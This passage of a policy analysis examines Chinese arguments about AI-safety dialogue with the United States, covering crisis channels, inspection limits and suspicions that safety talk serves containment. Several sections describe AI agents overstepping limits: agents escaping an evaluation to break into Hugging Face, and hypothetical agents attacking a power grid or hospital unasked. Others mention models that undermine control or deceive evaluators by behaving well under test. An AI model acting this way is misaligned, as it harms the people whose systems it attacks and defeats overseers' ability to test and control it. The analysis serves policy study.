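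Some Chinese writers accept that AI poses dangers but distrust rules to address them, because leading countries can write those rules to preserve their lead. Writing about military AI, Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (roughly, "trends in the global governance of AI security"), argue that the United States and Europe use non-binding rules to build their own advantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this suspicion some support during the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

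How much a rule would lock in a lead depends on its design. If both countries froze all development today, the leader would stay ahead, but a ban on systems above a fixed level of capability would bind the leader first and give the follower time to catch up. The pause that Zhou rejected in 2023 was a ban of this second kind, a six-month halt on systems more capable than GPT-4. He estimated that Chinese companies needed two years to reach GPT-4, so the pause would not have held them back and would have narrowed the gap. The lock-in argument is therefore strong against a general freeze but much weaker against a threshold, provided that China has a say in where the threshold is set and how the two sides measure capability.

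Staying out of talks would not protect China from rules made by others. Yao Xu warns of a vacuum in which "the fastest innovators dictate the rules by default". This is an argument for joining talks early, and it is based on the same fear of American dominance as the argument for refusing them.

### The brakes metaphor

Supporters of dialogue use much of the same vocabulary. A June 2023 essay, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, defends the pause letter that Zhou had dismissed. It argues that the purpose of controlling AI's risks is "not to hinder its development" but to keep it steady and healthy. Cai, in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), asks China and the United States to build "public-safety foundations for technological development". This phrasing probably makes the proposals easier for officials to accept, because nobody has to choose publicly between safety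 and growth.

The best-known example of this shared language compares AI to a car. Daniel Zhang, then the outgoing chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, said that pressing the accelerator and the brakes were "equally important", according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's AI development could be stop-and-go, as outgoing CEO highlights regulatory restraint*. Ding Xuexiang later used the comparison at Davos to present good brakes as a reason to drive faster.

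Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, applied the metaphor to relations between the two countries in May 2026. In an interview before Trump's visit to Beijing, he said that they should "check brakes before setting off" and engage in a "race to the top" on safety, AI Safety in China reported. His wording puts safety checks first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that growth should come before rules. But it does not imply that development should slow down, or indicate who would carry out the checks. Cai would welcome an exchange of methods for testing models, but says that China would not accept a review system that the United States had designed alone.

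## The case for discussing AI risk with the United States

Chinese supporters of dialogue mostly take the rivalry with the United States for granted. Cai writes that the two countries cannot return to a world without competition. Supporters argue that some of AI's dangers would hurt both countries whichever of them led. Two of the fullest versions of this argument are by Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying founded at Tsinghua.

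### Dangers that cross borders

Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xiao argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone. Her examples are cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation. A small group with a capable model might soon be able to do what once required a state laboratory, and the group could attack either country.

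Two countries need to talk about a danger that crosses borders when one country's precautions fail unless the other takes similar ones. Otherwise, each could strengthen its own defences. Geopolitechs gives an example in describing how Washington probably sees the matter. If the United States restricts access to a model that can automate cyberattacks and China releases an equivalent, criminals will use the Chinese one. The same holds with the countries reversed.

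Xue Lan said in Washington on 30 April 2026, at a public panel convened by the American senator Bernie Sanders, that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." The transcript is in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads.

The argument works well for models that anyone can copy and for systems that might spread across networks by themselves. It works less well for some other subjects that supporters propose. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, includes unemployment among the subjects for cooperation. China and the United States may both lose jobs to AI and could learn from each other's experience, but each can retrain its workers without the other's help.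 Neither depends on the other's employment policy in the way it depends on the other's policy on dangerous models.

### How a malfunction could become a crisis

Xiao also warns that one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. She raised this in May and developed it in September, in Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She mentions three kinds of fault: a false warning, a misclassification and a cyber action that nobody intended. An imaginary case of the third kind shows how each step could lead to the next:

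1. **Fault.** An American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent escapes the test and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. Nobody told it to.
2. **Detection.** The electricity company's engineers find the intrusion. They can see stolen passwords and altered files, which a hostile intelligence service might also have left.
3. **Attribution.** Chinese officials trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. They already distrust Washington, so they think a deliberate attack is the likeliest explanation.
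4. **Response.** The officials fear that the power will fail within hours. They decide that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous and disrupt an American network in return.
5. **Escalation.** American officials, who may not have heard about the escaped agent, see an unprovoked Chinese attack.

The first two steps have already happened between companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July, nine days after it began, that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that thought its power grid was under attack might respond sooner than that.

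Xiao uses the same incident to argue for cooperation, writing that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* describes a smaller role, in which Hugging Face used the model to analyse the intrusion after finding more restricted American models less useful.

A communication channel would matter most at the third and fourth steps. The American government could report the escaped agent before China had finished tracing it, or Chinese officials could ask about the intrusion before retaliating. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI while governments decide how to respond in a crisis. A contact point would therefore help little if the official who answered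 had never heard from the company running the test.

The official on the other end would also have to believe the message, and a real attacker might claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose that Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 70 per cent, that a government with a malfunctioning system would always report it, and that an attacker would falsely report a malfunction 60 per cent of the time. After a report, the officials should lower their estimate only to about 58 per cent. If the Americans also send instructions that stop the agent, which an attacker would do perhaps 5 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a channel needs to carry technical help as well as reassurance.

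Xiao cites no case in which a government has mistaken an AI malfunction for an attack, so her argument shows how a crisis could plausibly start but not how often to expect one. The argument is most persuasive for fast-moving incidents, where a few hours of delay could prevent a mistake. It is much less persuasive for a slow disinformation campaign that officials can investigate for weeks.

### Rivalry, responsibility and the power to convene

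Cai's paradox about seeking security through a technological lead resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which two rivals arm for defence and both end up in more danger. Cai adds two features specific to AI. Many risks appear only after companies have deployed a system widely, so a country that hurries may discover them late. AI will also be part of so many products that distrust could disrupt ordinary trade.

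An earlier Chinese article on military AI unintentionally illustrates the problem. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that American use of AI in weapons could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalate a crisis. They recommend that China cooperate more with Washington but also greatly improve its own capacity for AI-enabled warfare. An American planner could read the second recommendation as a reason to build more weapons.

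Despite the paradox, a technological lead may still help a country deter an attack or find flaws in its own networks before an enemy does. Cai's claim covers only competition without shared guardrails, such as incident reports and crisis communication. She doesn't estimate how much danger these guardrails would remove.

CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, argued in a 13 May 2026 paper that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards effective AI governance, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The claim is plausible for the most advanced models, because an agreement between the two would cover most of the companies that build them. It is weaker for the use of AI, which other governments can regulate without either country. Critics could also object that two powers would be deciding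 for everyone. Sun denies that cooperation is meant to create a "G2" and says that the two countries' capabilities give them special responsibilities.

Xue also argues from responsibility, but mainly China's. In a *People's Daily* interview published at the end of July 2026 and translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he says that China came late to earlier industrial revolutions but is among the leaders of this one. He argues that it therefore has a duty to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did before. He considers loss of control the most worrying AI risk and wants to avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers.

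This duty doesn't necessarily lead to talks with Washington. Xue told the *People's Daily* that there was little reason to expect more from the United States in this area at present, and that this made China's leadership even more important. Three months earlier, he had told an American audience that the two countries could collaborate on AI safety standards, technology and emergency protocols. He may well believe both, but for Chinese readers he connected responsibility more with WAICO and the United Nations than with a bilateral dialogue.

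Fu Ying sees rivalry between countries as part of the danger. According to AI Safety in China, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She had explained her reasoning in Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, which recounts a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. When Kissinger asked how China viewed AI safety, she replied that people could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with everyone else. But if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

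On this view, governments cannot wait for better relations before discussing catastrophe, because bad relations make catastrophe more likely. In the same article, however, Fu wrote that few people could realistically see much promise in cooperation, and she blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress.

### What the scientists add

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi start instead from the risk that engineers may be unable to control the AI systems they build. A system they cannot control could harm people everywhere, whatever its makers' nationality. Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, joined Xue at the Washington panel, whose title referred to AI's "existential risks". In May 2023 he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

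The scientists have set out their position mainly through joint statements with foreign colleagues. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior Chinese and foreign researchers that began in 2023. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, participants called AI safety a global public good and asked states to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them.

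In these statements, well-known Chinese researchers endorsed specific limits alongside foreigners two years before the 2026 talks, but the statements are weak evidence of how many Chinese scientists agree.

The two groups need different things from a dialogue. A crisis channel can work even if neither side understands why a system failed, but the scientists want research that would prevent the failure. If China and the United States were close allies, the misread malfunction Xiao describes would be much less dangerous, because each government would be inclined to believe the other's explanation. The scientists' problem would remain, since friendly governments can also lose control of a machine.

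Scientists also have a professional interest in open exchange. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies launched an initiative on AI governance that opposed "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific organisations had boycotted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, after it refused papers from some Chinese researchers because of American sanctions. The societies' appeal for cooperation was partly a protest at exclusion, so it is poor evidence of how worried they are about catastrophic risk.

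Until recently, scientists had a limited role in unofficial (Track II) meetings on AI between the two countries. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, published in June 2024, Xu and Sun complained that most participants came from foreign policy or the military. They wanted more researchers and company experts, who could work on safety tests and, they hoped, make the discussions less political. They also expected academics to avoid an "alarmist attitude" towards existential risks. This was odd, because the academics Yao and Zeng were among the Chinese participants most willing to raise those risks.

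Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI's risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese supporters of dialogue differ among themselves in much the same way.

### How Mythos changed the argument

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic feared misuse, so it gave access only to selected users. Chinese supporters of dialogue could now illustrate the general risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks with a specific model that its own maker considered too dangerous to release widely.

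On 11–12 February 2026, more than 40 Chinese and American participants met in Munich for a round of Track II talks organised by CISS and Brookings. They were already discussing the misuse of AI by non-state actors, as well as the meaning of "loss of control" (CISS, 2026). Jiang (2026), a Fudan University scholar who attended other events around the Munich conference, found European and American experts increasingly worried that non-state actors would use AI for cyberattacks.

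Geopolitechs compares the effect of Mythos to that of the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Chernobyl disaster, which pushed governments into agreements after long abstract debate. The comparison probably exaggerates what had happened by May. Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe, whereas Mythos had shown what an attacker might be able to do.

Among the Chinese texts published around Trump's visit, CICIR's paper shows the influence of Mythos most clearly. It cites the model as an example of how fast AI is advancing and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises. Xiao's and Cai's essays from the same week discuss cyberattacks but do not mention Mythos. Cai calls the attackers "small, malign actors", a phrase she takes from the American columnist Thomas Friedman. The summit would have prompted essays about AI anyway, so their timing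 is little evidence of the model's influence.

Mythos may have mattered more by giving the US government a concrete reason to want the dialogue that Chinese supporters had sought for years. Official contact on AI had largely stalled until late April, when a US Treasury official said AI would be on the summit agenda. After the summit, Bessent said the planned talks were aimed at keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

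The same model also strengthened the case for relying less on the United States. Li Yan, who directs the president's office at CICIR, saw Anthropic's restrictions as an attempt to create an exclusive club and preserve a technological lead. She concludes in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li 2026) that China urgently needs independent technology, but she also calls for multilateral cooperation on AI's risks. Her article appeared three weeks after her institute's paper used Mythos to argue for joint leadership with Washington.

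Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, NDTV reports. He called for stronger AI security. From his position, such a model is dangerous both because terrorists might obtain it and because an American company and its government partners already have it. An agreement to keep it from terrorists would address only the first danger. Mythos therefore gave Chinese officials reason to prepare against Washington as well as to talk to it.

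### Whether AI is only the occasion

Many supporters of dialogue are specialists in diplomacy, so a sceptic may suspect that they mainly want calmer relations and see AI as a convenient topic for talks. Some of their 2026 writing supports this suspicion. Xiao describes AI safety as one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible, and Sun hopes that joint AI projects could modestly improve overall relations.

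CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) fits the suspicion best. Researchers at the think tank's Institute of American Studies wrote it to find a framework for stable relations between the two countries, according to its opening, and AI is one subject within that framework. The day after the paper was published, Xi used its formula, "constructive strategic stability", in his talks with Trump, according to Shi's *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*. The AI passage is therefore part of a diplomatic plan that the leadership was adopting at the time.

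Fu's record is harder to explain this way. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026) summarises her later reflections on the event, which focus on relations between the major powers and do not mention AI risk. But a short summary may leave out a lot, and her interest in the subject goes back years. CISS and Brookings began their talks on AI and international security in October 2019. Xiao and colleagues write that the two had held 14 rounds by mid-2026 and published three reports on AI terminology. Agreeing on definitions is slow and attracts little publicity, and people who wanted only a friendly meeting could have chosen an easier task.

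Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* describes an early project on AI-enabled weapons, which tried to reach agreement on norms such as a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams. Xu and Sun's complaint in a 2024 article that diplomats dominated the meetings also counts against the objection, since people who cared only about diplomatic contact would have had little reason to make it.

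These earlier texts show that the supporters' interest in AI did not come from Mythos or Trump's visit. They are less useful for telling whether a supporter was worried about AI or about relations with the United States, because the foreign-policy scholars were usually worried about both. In her reply to Kissinger, at least as she remembered it in 2025, Fu treated conflict between the two countries as what would let machines escape control, so she already saw calmer relations as part of AI safety.

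The objection applies least to the scientists. In their joint statements, which Canadians and Europeans also signed, they call for limits on AI, not for better relations between Beijing and Washington.

Motives matter more for some forms of cooperation than for others. An emergency contact point could prevent a mistaken retaliation regardless of why it was created. But negotiators who mainly want goodwill have a reason to choose easy subjects, and Xiao herself recommends child protection and employment because the two governments could most easily show goodwill there. Loss of control over AI would be much harder to discuss, because a serious conversation might require each side to admit what its own systems had done.

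## What dialogue supporters would discuss, and on what conditions

China agreed in May 2026 to talk to the United States about AI, but in September Xiao wrote that it had yet to set out a clear public agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Chinese scholars have offered more detail than their government. Four of the fullest proposals come from Xiao and Sun Chenghao at Tsinghua, Cai Cuihong at Fudan, and Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR. The proposals are not statements of government policy.

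### Small steps

Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), calls sweeping agreements unrealistic and recommends narrow ones, citing the hotlines that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War. She wants experts to compare methods for evaluating models and to agree on terms. She also suggests joint or parallel exercises in which one side's system fails and the other might misread the failure. In a parallel exercise, each government would presumably work through the same scenario at home and compare conclusions afterwards, revealing less about its crisis procedures than in a joint one.

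The idea of using scenarios predates the current talks. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, hoped that specific cases would stop officials from spending the meeting on sanctions. They also wanted Track II meetings before official talks to identify disagreements and after them to work out the details.

By September 2026 Xiao was proposing more measures. To reduce AI-enabled cyberattacks, she suggested that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She presented these as measures against misuse by non-state actors, but the lists would mainly restrain the two governments, since criminals will not sign them. That may make the lists more valuable and also harder to negotiate. To address malfunctions, she proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss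 testing before release, incident reports and the classification of risks.

Americans at Track II meetings have suggested similar starting points, including biosecurity tests and controls on what AI agents are permitted to do, according to Geopolitechs. Some also want both countries to build a shutdown switch into frontier systems, a far more ambitious idea than Xiao's working group.

### Fixed lines and adjustable ones

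Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, starts from the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed in Lima in November 2024. He wants Britain, France and Russia to join this understanding, and he wants to take it to the United Nations. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons, once Track II participants have discussed which ones. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said that the two countries' leaders agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. This is broader than the Lima principle but no more precise.

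Sun also wants operational rules, developed by dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and looking for the risks in each. For example, software might wrongly classify a radar signal as a missile and recommend retaliation to a president who has ten minutes to decide. The president gives the order, so a person is formally in control, but the decision rests mostly on the software's recommendation. A rule that officers must check the original radar data might catch this problem, which a rule about the final order would miss.

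Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and he thinks both sides should weigh AI's possible benefits there. He therefore wants red lines within these systems that both sides can accept, although he doesn't propose any. He also advises against rushing into substantive military talks, because neither country is likely to be open about its nuclear forces soon. The same secrecy would make it hard to get the detail his risk assessments would need. Scholars and retired officers could avoid part of this problem by studying an imaginary command system.

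Liu Chong doubts that fixed red lines suit AI in general, because the technology changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. The South Korean outlet Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 30 September 2026 that he prefers a system in which the response rises and falls with the risk. The two countries would need common answers to three questions:

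- How much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents?
- At what point should growing risk make a developer slow or stop training?

Answering the last question means setting a threshold, so Liu's system would still contain lines, but governments could move them. They might require a developer to keep extra records at one level of risk, cut a model's internet access at the next and stop training at the highest. If experiments showed that some behaviour was more dangerous than expected, governments could assign it to a higher level without negotiating a new agreement. But a government whose companies were about to reach the highest level could also press to have the behaviour assigned to a lower one.

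Sun's subject suits a fixed line better than Liu's, because the danger of letting an agent use the internet depends on what the latest model can do, while whether a person must authorise a nuclear launch doesn't.

Liu's common vocabulary may also take years to develop. According to Xiao and colleagues, Tsinghua and Brookings published separate reports on terminology even after many rounds of talks.

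### The conditions

Cai gives the clearest account of what China should ask for in return. Her conditions are reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

Reciprocity means that both countries write the standards and both provide information. Cai would have them exchange incident reports, ways of detecting deepfakes and methods of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She says China can support compatible test formats but cannot treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also rules out "intrusive audits" of training data, core engineering parameters or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). An article in Beijing Review (2026) is more accommodating on standards and calls for the two countries to discuss recognising each other's.

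The condition on boundaries would limit the talks to high-risk subjects, such as attacks on infrastructure, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Cai doesn't want security to become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. This boundary would be hard to apply, because a civilian agent built on an open-source model could attack a power station. It would work better to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones instead of exempting whole kinds of technology.

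Cai uses "openness" to mean that the two powers should include others, and she wants a role for the United Nations, international standards bodies and groups such as BRICS. Beijing and Washington could still have a private crisis channel, but they would find it harder to write general rules alone.

Xiao focuses more on the conditions around the meetings. She asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue and to tone down talk of rivalry. She also wants researchers to be able to attend without fearing trouble over later travel, perhaps because the meetings are held online or in a third country. Her request on sanctions is modest, since it concerns timing and would leave existing American restrictions in place.

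Some Chinese experts would set conditions beyond good timing. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Western security thinking often treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats it as a precondition for cooperation. She argues that AI weakens the case for the Chinese view, because limited cooperation requires a shared understanding of the risks more than strategic trust.

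Chinese observers also worry that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, and that Washington might then use the limits China had accepted as evidence that China was "non-compliant", Geopolitechs reports. Reciprocity offers little protection against this, because it ends when one side leaves. Xiao's small steps offer more protection, since China would lose little if the United States abandoned an emergency contact point.

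According to Newspim, Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. He also calls for closer supervision of frontier companies, so that a few of them don't decide how the world governs AI. An American negotiator could object that asking one side to go first is not reciprocal. Liu's defenders could answer that Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which CNA describes as systems that anyone can download, inspect and modify. This is a reasonable answer about the weights, but publishing them doesn't reveal a model's training data, its maker's internal tests or the accidents during its development.

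Americans also want to limit what the two countries discuss. Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises both countries not to explain how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialist knowledge that could increase biological risks. The first limit would exclude part of the red-teaming that Cai wants to discuss.

The table compares the four proposals. "Not stated" means that the author gives no position, not that China would agree.

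| Proposal | Topic | Instrument | What China would disclose | What China would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Misuse, malfunctions and social effects | Exercises, working group, contact points, voluntary lists | Accidents, vulnerabilities and experience of testing | Not stated |
| Sun | AI in nuclear command; cross-border civilian risks | Wider agreement on human control, red lines, risk assessments | Not stated | Not stated, though he expects little openness about nuclear forces |
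| Cai | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, nuclear red lines | Incident reports, crisis communication, compatible tests | Incidents and testing methods, if the United States does the same | Audits of weights, training data or core parameters; standards set by one side |
| Liu Chong | Dangerous autonomy, security incidents, when to stop training | Shared terms and adjustable responses | Not stated; American companies would lead | Core technology and model parameters, which he sees no need to share |

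### The inspection problem

If both governments promised to keep their companies from releasing any model that attacks hospital networks, each would want to check the other's models. Inspectors with "white-box" access could examine a model's weights, code and training data, while those with "black-box" access could only give it tasks and watch what it did.

White-box inspectors would see far more than they needed. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its development, and the training data might contain confidential material from factories or government offices. Geopolitechs writes that some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could become a channel for American intelligence, and that Beijing would probably see deep white-box inspection as crossing a red line. Even full access might not be conclusive, because researchers still have only a limited ability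 to explain a large model's behaviour from its internal workings.

Black-box inspection protects these secrets but can miss the danger. If a model attacked a hospital in one of every 10,000 tasks, inspectors who gave it 1,000 tasks would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attack. Customers who then gave it a million tasks should expect about 100 attacks. More tests could reveal rare faults, but not if the model recognised a test and behaved well, or if the company submitted a safer version than the one it sold. Chinese standards writers take the first possibility seriously enough to mention models that deceive their evaluators in the third version of TC260's framework, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. So although a failed test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, a pass is much weaker evidence that it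 is safe.

China objects mainly to foreign inspectors, since its own regulators already have some power to inspect how AI systems are built. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services for the Chinese public, although the rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Each government could therefore inspect its own companies and send the other a summary. This would keep secrets within each country, but each government would have to trust the other's summary.

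Open-weight models would allow some joint testing without requiring any company to admit an inspector. American and Chinese testers could download the same Chinese model, run the same tests and compare scores to learn whether they measured danger in the same way. This would not work for closed American models or unreleased Chinese ones.

Some promises need more inspection than others. Xiao's contact points could work with little inspection, because a country can hardly overlook an attack that shuts its hospitals and would often discover that the other side had failed to report it. Liu's rules on stopping training could not, because a country might never learn of a secret training run that continued past the agreed stopping point. Sun's nuclear rules would also be hard to check, because neither country will readily let foreigners examine the software in its command centres.

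### If a Chinese agent disabled an American hospital network

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company's AI agent is repairing software for a customer. At midnight, without being asked, it breaks into an American hospital group's network and locks the patient records. By one o'clock, ambulances are taking patients elsewhere. At three, the company's engineers discover what the agent has done, and at six, American investigators trace the attack to China.

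China can warn the United States before six only if the company quickly tells its own government. Paul Triolo told VOA, an American broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for when to tell each other. This case would probably meet the threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA almost the same example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. A group of hospitals may or may not count as such infrastructure.

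The next table applies each proposal to the case.

| Proposal | Who would hear | When | With what data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | The emergency contact point in an American agency | Silent on a deadline | Information about the failure and any vulnerability; silent on details |
| Sun | Silent; his operational rules concern nuclear weapons | Silent | Silent |
| Cai | The American government, through incident reporting or crisis communication | Silent on a deadline, though she also wants early warning | Whatever the United States would provide in return, without weights, training data or core parameters |
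| Liu Chong | Silent | Silent; the agreed level of risk could determine the urgency | A description in shared terms, without core technology or parameters |

Without a deadline, the warning could come too late to do any good. A message from Beijing at half past three might help the hospital and would suggest that China had nothing to hide, but the same message at seven, after the Americans had traced the attack, would sound like an excuse.

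The hospital would need to know which servers the agent was using, which passwords it had stolen, whether other copies were running and how to stop them. China could provide all this without breaking Cai's conditions, so secrecy need not delay the first message. The agent's full records would be more sensitive, because they might show how the company builds its products or what the agent had done to other customers.

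American officials would make a harder request weeks later, when they asked why the agent had attacked a hospital and whether it might do so again. The answer might lie in the training data, which Cai would not let them audit. The company could offer to run American tests itself and report the results, but the officials would again have to trust a summary.

The two governments could settle some of these details in advance. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, based partly on an existing arrangement for the two countries' militaries to discuss safety at sea. Officials at these meetings could agree on a reporting deadline and a standard form for the first message. They could then use one of Xiao's exercises to find out how long a Chinese company's report takes to reach an American hospital.

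## The case that American safety talk serves containment

Plans for contact points and shared tests assume that Americans who warn about AI mainly want to prevent a disaster. Some Chinese commentators reject that assumption and see American talk of AI safety mainly as a way to hold back China's development. They may fear an AI accident themselves and still believe that Washington and American companies are using that fear to protect their lead.

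In September 2026, Chinese newspapers loudly argued that American talk of AI safety serves to contain China, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down and the American government to deny China advanced chips. The suspicion predates the essay and is based on Americans' earlier behavior.

### Grounds for suspicion

A leading country has a reason to ask for restraint when its lead shrinks. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington habitually seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Estimates from the spring of 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind the best American ones. In 2023, Zhou Hongyi estimated the gap at about two years.

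A narrow lead also makes it riskier for the United States to impose safety rules on its companies alone. If Washington required them to submit their most powerful models for review before release, Chinese companies would narrow the gap, so Washington would want China to adopt similar reviews. An American official would make this request whether they feared a catastrophe or cared only about staying ahead.

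Amodei's own record fits the supposed pattern of Americans calling for restraint when their lead shrinks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the American lead was longer, and that he has become convinced of the need only in recent months. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. This is plausible. AI became more dangerous over the same years in which Chinese companies caught up, so timing is poor evidence of motive. The 2023 pause letter also counts against the pattern, since its American signatories asked for restraint when their country's lead was comfortable.

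The link between safety proposals and chip controls is better evidence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general American concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into concern about China. Policymakers then supported American AI companies while trying to slow China down, beginning with the export controls of October 2022.

Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually cautious, has repeatedly asked for controls on chip exports to China. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate committee in December that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He criticised the Biden administration for doing too little to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". At Davos the next month, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear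 weapons to North Korea, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He also said that the United States could not slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

In a letter of 27 July 2026, Amodei called chip restrictions the most direct way to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The Brazilian report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) describes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks as a secondary concern in the letter. That order matters to a Chinese reader because it puts the dangers that might justify cooperation below the danger that China will become too strong.

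Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". He may well be sincere, but the policy he supports is still meant to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes Beijing's difficulty in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). She asks "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

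Chinese experts also object that Washington wants other countries to accept rules it lacks at home. Geopolitechs describes Chinese participants in Track II meetings who believe China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI regulation, while the United States has no basic federal framework. They ask why Americans should lead the conversation on safety. Others argue that a government truly worried about frontier AI would restrain its own companies before approaching anyone else's.

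American participants respond that California has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and that federal agencies already apply consumer-protection and cybersecurity rules to AI companies. These examples rebut the claim that the United States has no regulation, but they don't address the complaint about Congress and the White House. On 15 September 2026, according to Reuters, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was still proposing what a federal law on frontier AI might contain.

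The complaint is therefore strong against American officials who ask China for limits, but weaker against Amodei, who also wants limits in the United States. And China does not already have the rules on loss of control that Americans seek.

The remaining grievance is that the United States did not invite China to a meeting of national AI safety institutes it organised in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva talks of May 2024. Chinese critics can reasonably say that a country left out when others compare methods will later have to live with those methods. But China had no counterpart institute until CnAISDA began in February 2025. American officials also complained after Geneva that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials who did not engage seriously with frontier risks, according to Geopolitechs. These circumstances make the decision easier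 to understand, although the Americans could still have invited Chinese scientists as observers.

### What Amodei asked for

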